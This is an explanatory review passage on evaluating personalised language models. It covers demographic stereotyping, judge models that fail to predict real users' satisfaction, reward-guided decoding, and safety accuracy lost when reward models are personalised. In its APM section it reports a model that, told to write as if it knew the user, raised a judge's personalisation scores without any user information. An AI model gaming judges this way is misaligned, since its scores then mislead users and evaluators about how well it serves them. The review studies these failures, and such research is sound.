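A demographic profile may improve predictions by moving a model's answers towards what is typical of the person's group. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey as 1,000 real respondents. Adding a demographic profile raised the average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the person's own from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The same comparison using other group members'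 answers instead of GPT-5.1's gave a figure of about 50%.

The 81% is less of a problem than it looks. If you know only someone's age, education and region, the most accurate guess is near the average for people like them, and a model that always guessed the group's centre would score nearly 100%. But treating such a guess as knowledge of the individual would be a mistake.

Zhong and colleagues recommend conversation histories instead of demographic labels. When GPT-5.1 read simulated conversations based on the same people, the 81% fell to 32%. But the correlation between its answers and theirs also fell, to 0.54 for conversations about careers and 0.57 for conversations about investments, both lower than with no information at all. Its answers moved away from the group without moving closer to the person. Real conversations may be more informative than simulated ones, but the researchers'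 check on 80 PRISM conversations measured only distance from the group, not accuracy.

### Judges tested against real users

Asking the user is the most direct way to find out whether a judge understands them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher selects, then proposes ways to tailor a report and writes it.

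Judge models given a simulated user's profile chose personalised proposals over generic ones in 91–95% of comparisons. However, the five real users in a pilot study liked about 60% of each kind.

In the main study, 21 computer science researchers used the assistant for 90 minutes each and made 1,044 judgments in total. They were satisfied 73% of the time. Their complaints included profiles that applied one paper's approach to all of a person's work, and proposals so specific that they would have left out useful material. The automatic tests had caught none of the nine most common problems.

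Balepur and colleagues then asked four judge models to predict whether users had been satisfied. The judges had the same material as the users, plus a definition of the problem to look for and six examples. Each disliked item came with two liked ones, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that. The test was deliberately hard, because one of the liked items closely resembled the disliked one in style. A judge trained on many such cases might do better, but the result shows that an untrained judge's approval is weak evidence that these users were satisfied.

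High agreement with human annotators doesn't show that a judge model has picked the response the user would prefer. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge model agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. The annotators were graduate students who read the same profiles as the judge and picked the more personalised and useful response. This shows that the judge interprets a profile much as other readers do, but the person described might disagree with all of them.

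Model judges and human readers can also interpret profiles differently. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), two human annotators each identified 94% of the responses that failed to use personal information when they should have. The best reported judge, Kimi K2.5, identified 64%. It identified more cases of excessive personalisation than the humans did (70% against 56%), but it also wrongly flagged 26% of good responses, compared with 5.5% for the humans. Part of its advantage may therefore come from flagging responses more readily.

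### Better evaluators without better outputs

If an evaluator predicts a user's choices well, a developer may want to use it to steer a language model towards answers the user will like. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether more accurate reward models are better at this.

They used *reward-guided decoding*, which changes a model's output without training a new model for each user. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each likely next token, the method calculates

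log-probability from the language model + weight × reward for the text so far

and picks the token with the highest total. The reward model therefore has to judge unfinished sentences, although developers usually test it on complete answers.

Rezk and colleagues first checked whether the combined score still favoured the answer the user had preferred. On two preference datasets, the Kendall correlation between how often it did and the reward model's ordinary accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31. On PRISM, the most accurate reward model ignored who the user was. It got 78% right, compared with 74% for the best personalised model.

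For the final output, they used researchers' paper titles. A language model had to write a title from an abstract, and the researchers measured how many words it shared with the author's own title, using a score called ROUGE-1. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the results included:

| Method | Reward model's accuracy | Guided title beats unguided one, according to the same reward model | Word overlap with real title |
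|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for everyone | 85% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| Reward model for everyone, second version | 85% | 84% | 38.9 |
| LoRE, personalised | 66% | 74% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg, personalised | 67% | 70% | 45.9 |
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

Reward models nearly 20 points apart in accuracy led to equally good titles. A reward model shouldn't be used to grade the outputs it has guided, as the third column shows. By its own scores, the second version improved 84% of the titles, but word overlap fell by nearly 7 points. With a language model of this size, showing it some of the user's earlier work was better than using any reward model, but this wasn't true of the smallest language model.

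These results are a good reason to test outputs directly, but they don't show that evaluator accuracy is irrelevant. With each of the four language models tested, the first reward model, LoRE and MPU-Avg had almost identical word overlap. They may have produced nearly the same titles, in which case the reward had too little influence for its accuracy to matter.

The titles are also a poor test of taste. The rejected title in each pair came from another researcher's paper on a similar topic, so a reward model could pick the right title by checking which one fitted the abstract. This would explain why the personalised models had no advantage. An author might also prefer a generated title to their own, but that title would count as a failure under a word-overlap measure.

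The gap may be smaller for an evaluator that chooses between finished drafts, because it doesn't have to judge half-written sentences. Rezk and colleagues left this method out because generating several drafts for every request is slow. In a small test of the method, Ma and colleagues found only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the drafts it chose.

### Costs to accuracy and safety

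Training an evaluator on one person's choices can also make it worse at things that shouldn't depend on the person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods of learning preferences, ranging from one reward model for everyone to a separate one for each user. They used three datasets that differ greatly in how much users disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs where at least 30% dissent from the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
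|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 5 real | 27% | 81–87% |

The study's best-known figure is a gap of up to 36% between methods in how accurately reward models predict users' choices when users strongly disagree. The comparison involved no new answers, so the figure doesn't measure how much users would like the answers that result from each method.

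The gap can be this large because of the design of P-SOUPS. Its users have opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style, so following the majority is little better than guessing. They are also perfectly consistent, so a method that identifies their preferences can be right nearly every time. On the summaries, where real people mostly agreed, all the methods performed about equally well except one, which put examples of the user's choices in a prompt and did worse.

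The other well-known figure, up to 20% "safety misalignment", comes from a different test. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its accuracy on safety and reasoning then fell by up to 20% on RewardBench, a set of paired answers where one is better by a common standard. The figure measures this drop in the reward model's accuracy, not an increase in harmful answers from an assistant, although an assistant trained with that reward model could become less safe.

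The losses occurred on the two simulated datasets. On the summaries, safety and reasoning barely changed, but there was also little to gain from personalising. The P-SOUPS users hadn't asked for unsafe answers, so the training probably weakened abilities that had nothing to do with their tastes. Training the same reward model on an equal number of pooled choices would show whether personalisation caused the losses or whether any narrow training would have.

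Personalisation did help the people whom a pooled score serves worst. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward model did not work for this user, a separate one did, and the method with the best average accuracy worked only partly. Abandoning personalisation to protect safety would therefore leave such users badly served. It would be better to leave the safety evaluator unchanged and train a separate one for taste.

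### Scores without a common yardstick

Even accurate personal scores are hard to compare between users. If an evaluator gives one letter 8 out of 10 for Anna and another letter 6 for Ben, Anna is not necessarily better served.

Shirali and colleagues pointed out that a person's choices don't determine the zero point of their scale, so an average over Anna's scores for one model and Ben's scores for another is meaningless.

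Differences in score are also hard to compare between users. If Anna picks the blunt draft 90% of the time, her scores for the two drafts differ by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If Ben picks it 60% of the time, his differ by about 0.4. Ben may care less than Anna, or he may care just as much and vote carelessly.

A judge model that gives marks out of 10 has a fixed scale on paper, but it may use the scale differently for different users. Suppose it gives models A and B these scores:

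| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 5 |

If the judge used a wider range for Ben and gave model B an 8 instead of a 4, model B would lead 7 to 5.5, even though neither user's order of preference would have changed. We could avoid the problem by counting how many users prefer each model, but that discards how much they care, just as a pooled ranking does.

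Personal scores are also harder to audit. Anyone with the right expertise can check whether a letter states the landlord's deadline correctly, but only Ben can confirm that the letter suits him. To test that claim, an outside auditor would need his private profile and some of his later choices.

A judge can easily reward writing that only sounds personalised. *APM* (2026) told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. The judge's scores for personalisation still went up. Giving the judge a user profile reduced the effect but did not remove it.

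The solution in *APM* is to give simulated users arbitrary preferences, so that each principle of style is equally likely to be something the user wants or something the user wants to avoid. If an answer would score a out of 10 with a user who wants the principle followed, it should score 11 − a with a user who wants the opposite. An assistant that ignores the user then averages

(a + 11 − a) / 2 = 5.5

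however biased the judge is. This gives every assistant the same baseline, and only those that adapt to the user can reliably beat it. But real tastes aren't arbitrary, so the method tests whether an assistant can adapt, not how much its users would benefit.

### Keeping correctness apart from taste

The safer design for the tenants' letters checks accuracy before taste. That first check could also cover every other requirement that all users share, such as answering the question. The personal score would then choose only among outputs that pass.

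The share of outputs that pass can be compared between users, and an auditor can check it without seeing anyone's profile. It can also reveal harm that a personal score would hide. Balepur and colleagues separately checked whether their assistant's proposals contradicted the user's question. Depending on the model, 89–94% of generic proposals were consistent with the question, compared with 72–84% of personalised ones. Judges who had the profile preferred these same personalised proposals more than nine times in ten.

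Some requirements apply only to certain users but are not matters of taste. A recipe with peanuts is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a peanut allergy. The evaluator needs information about the allergy, but it should treat it as a condition the recipe must meet, not as one preference among many. A cautious rule would let a profile add requirements but never remove them. This would work for the recipe but would be too strict for a nurse who needs dosage information that a system might withhold from the general public.

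A developer also has to decide what belongs on the common list. Factual accuracy is an easy case, but offensiveness isn't, because groups of annotators differ in what they find offensive. If the developer puts offensiveness on the common list, it has to choose one standard for everyone, which overrides the people who disagree, as the pooled ranking did. If it leaves offensiveness to the personal score, it relies on profiles that can make judges worse at representing the groups concerned.
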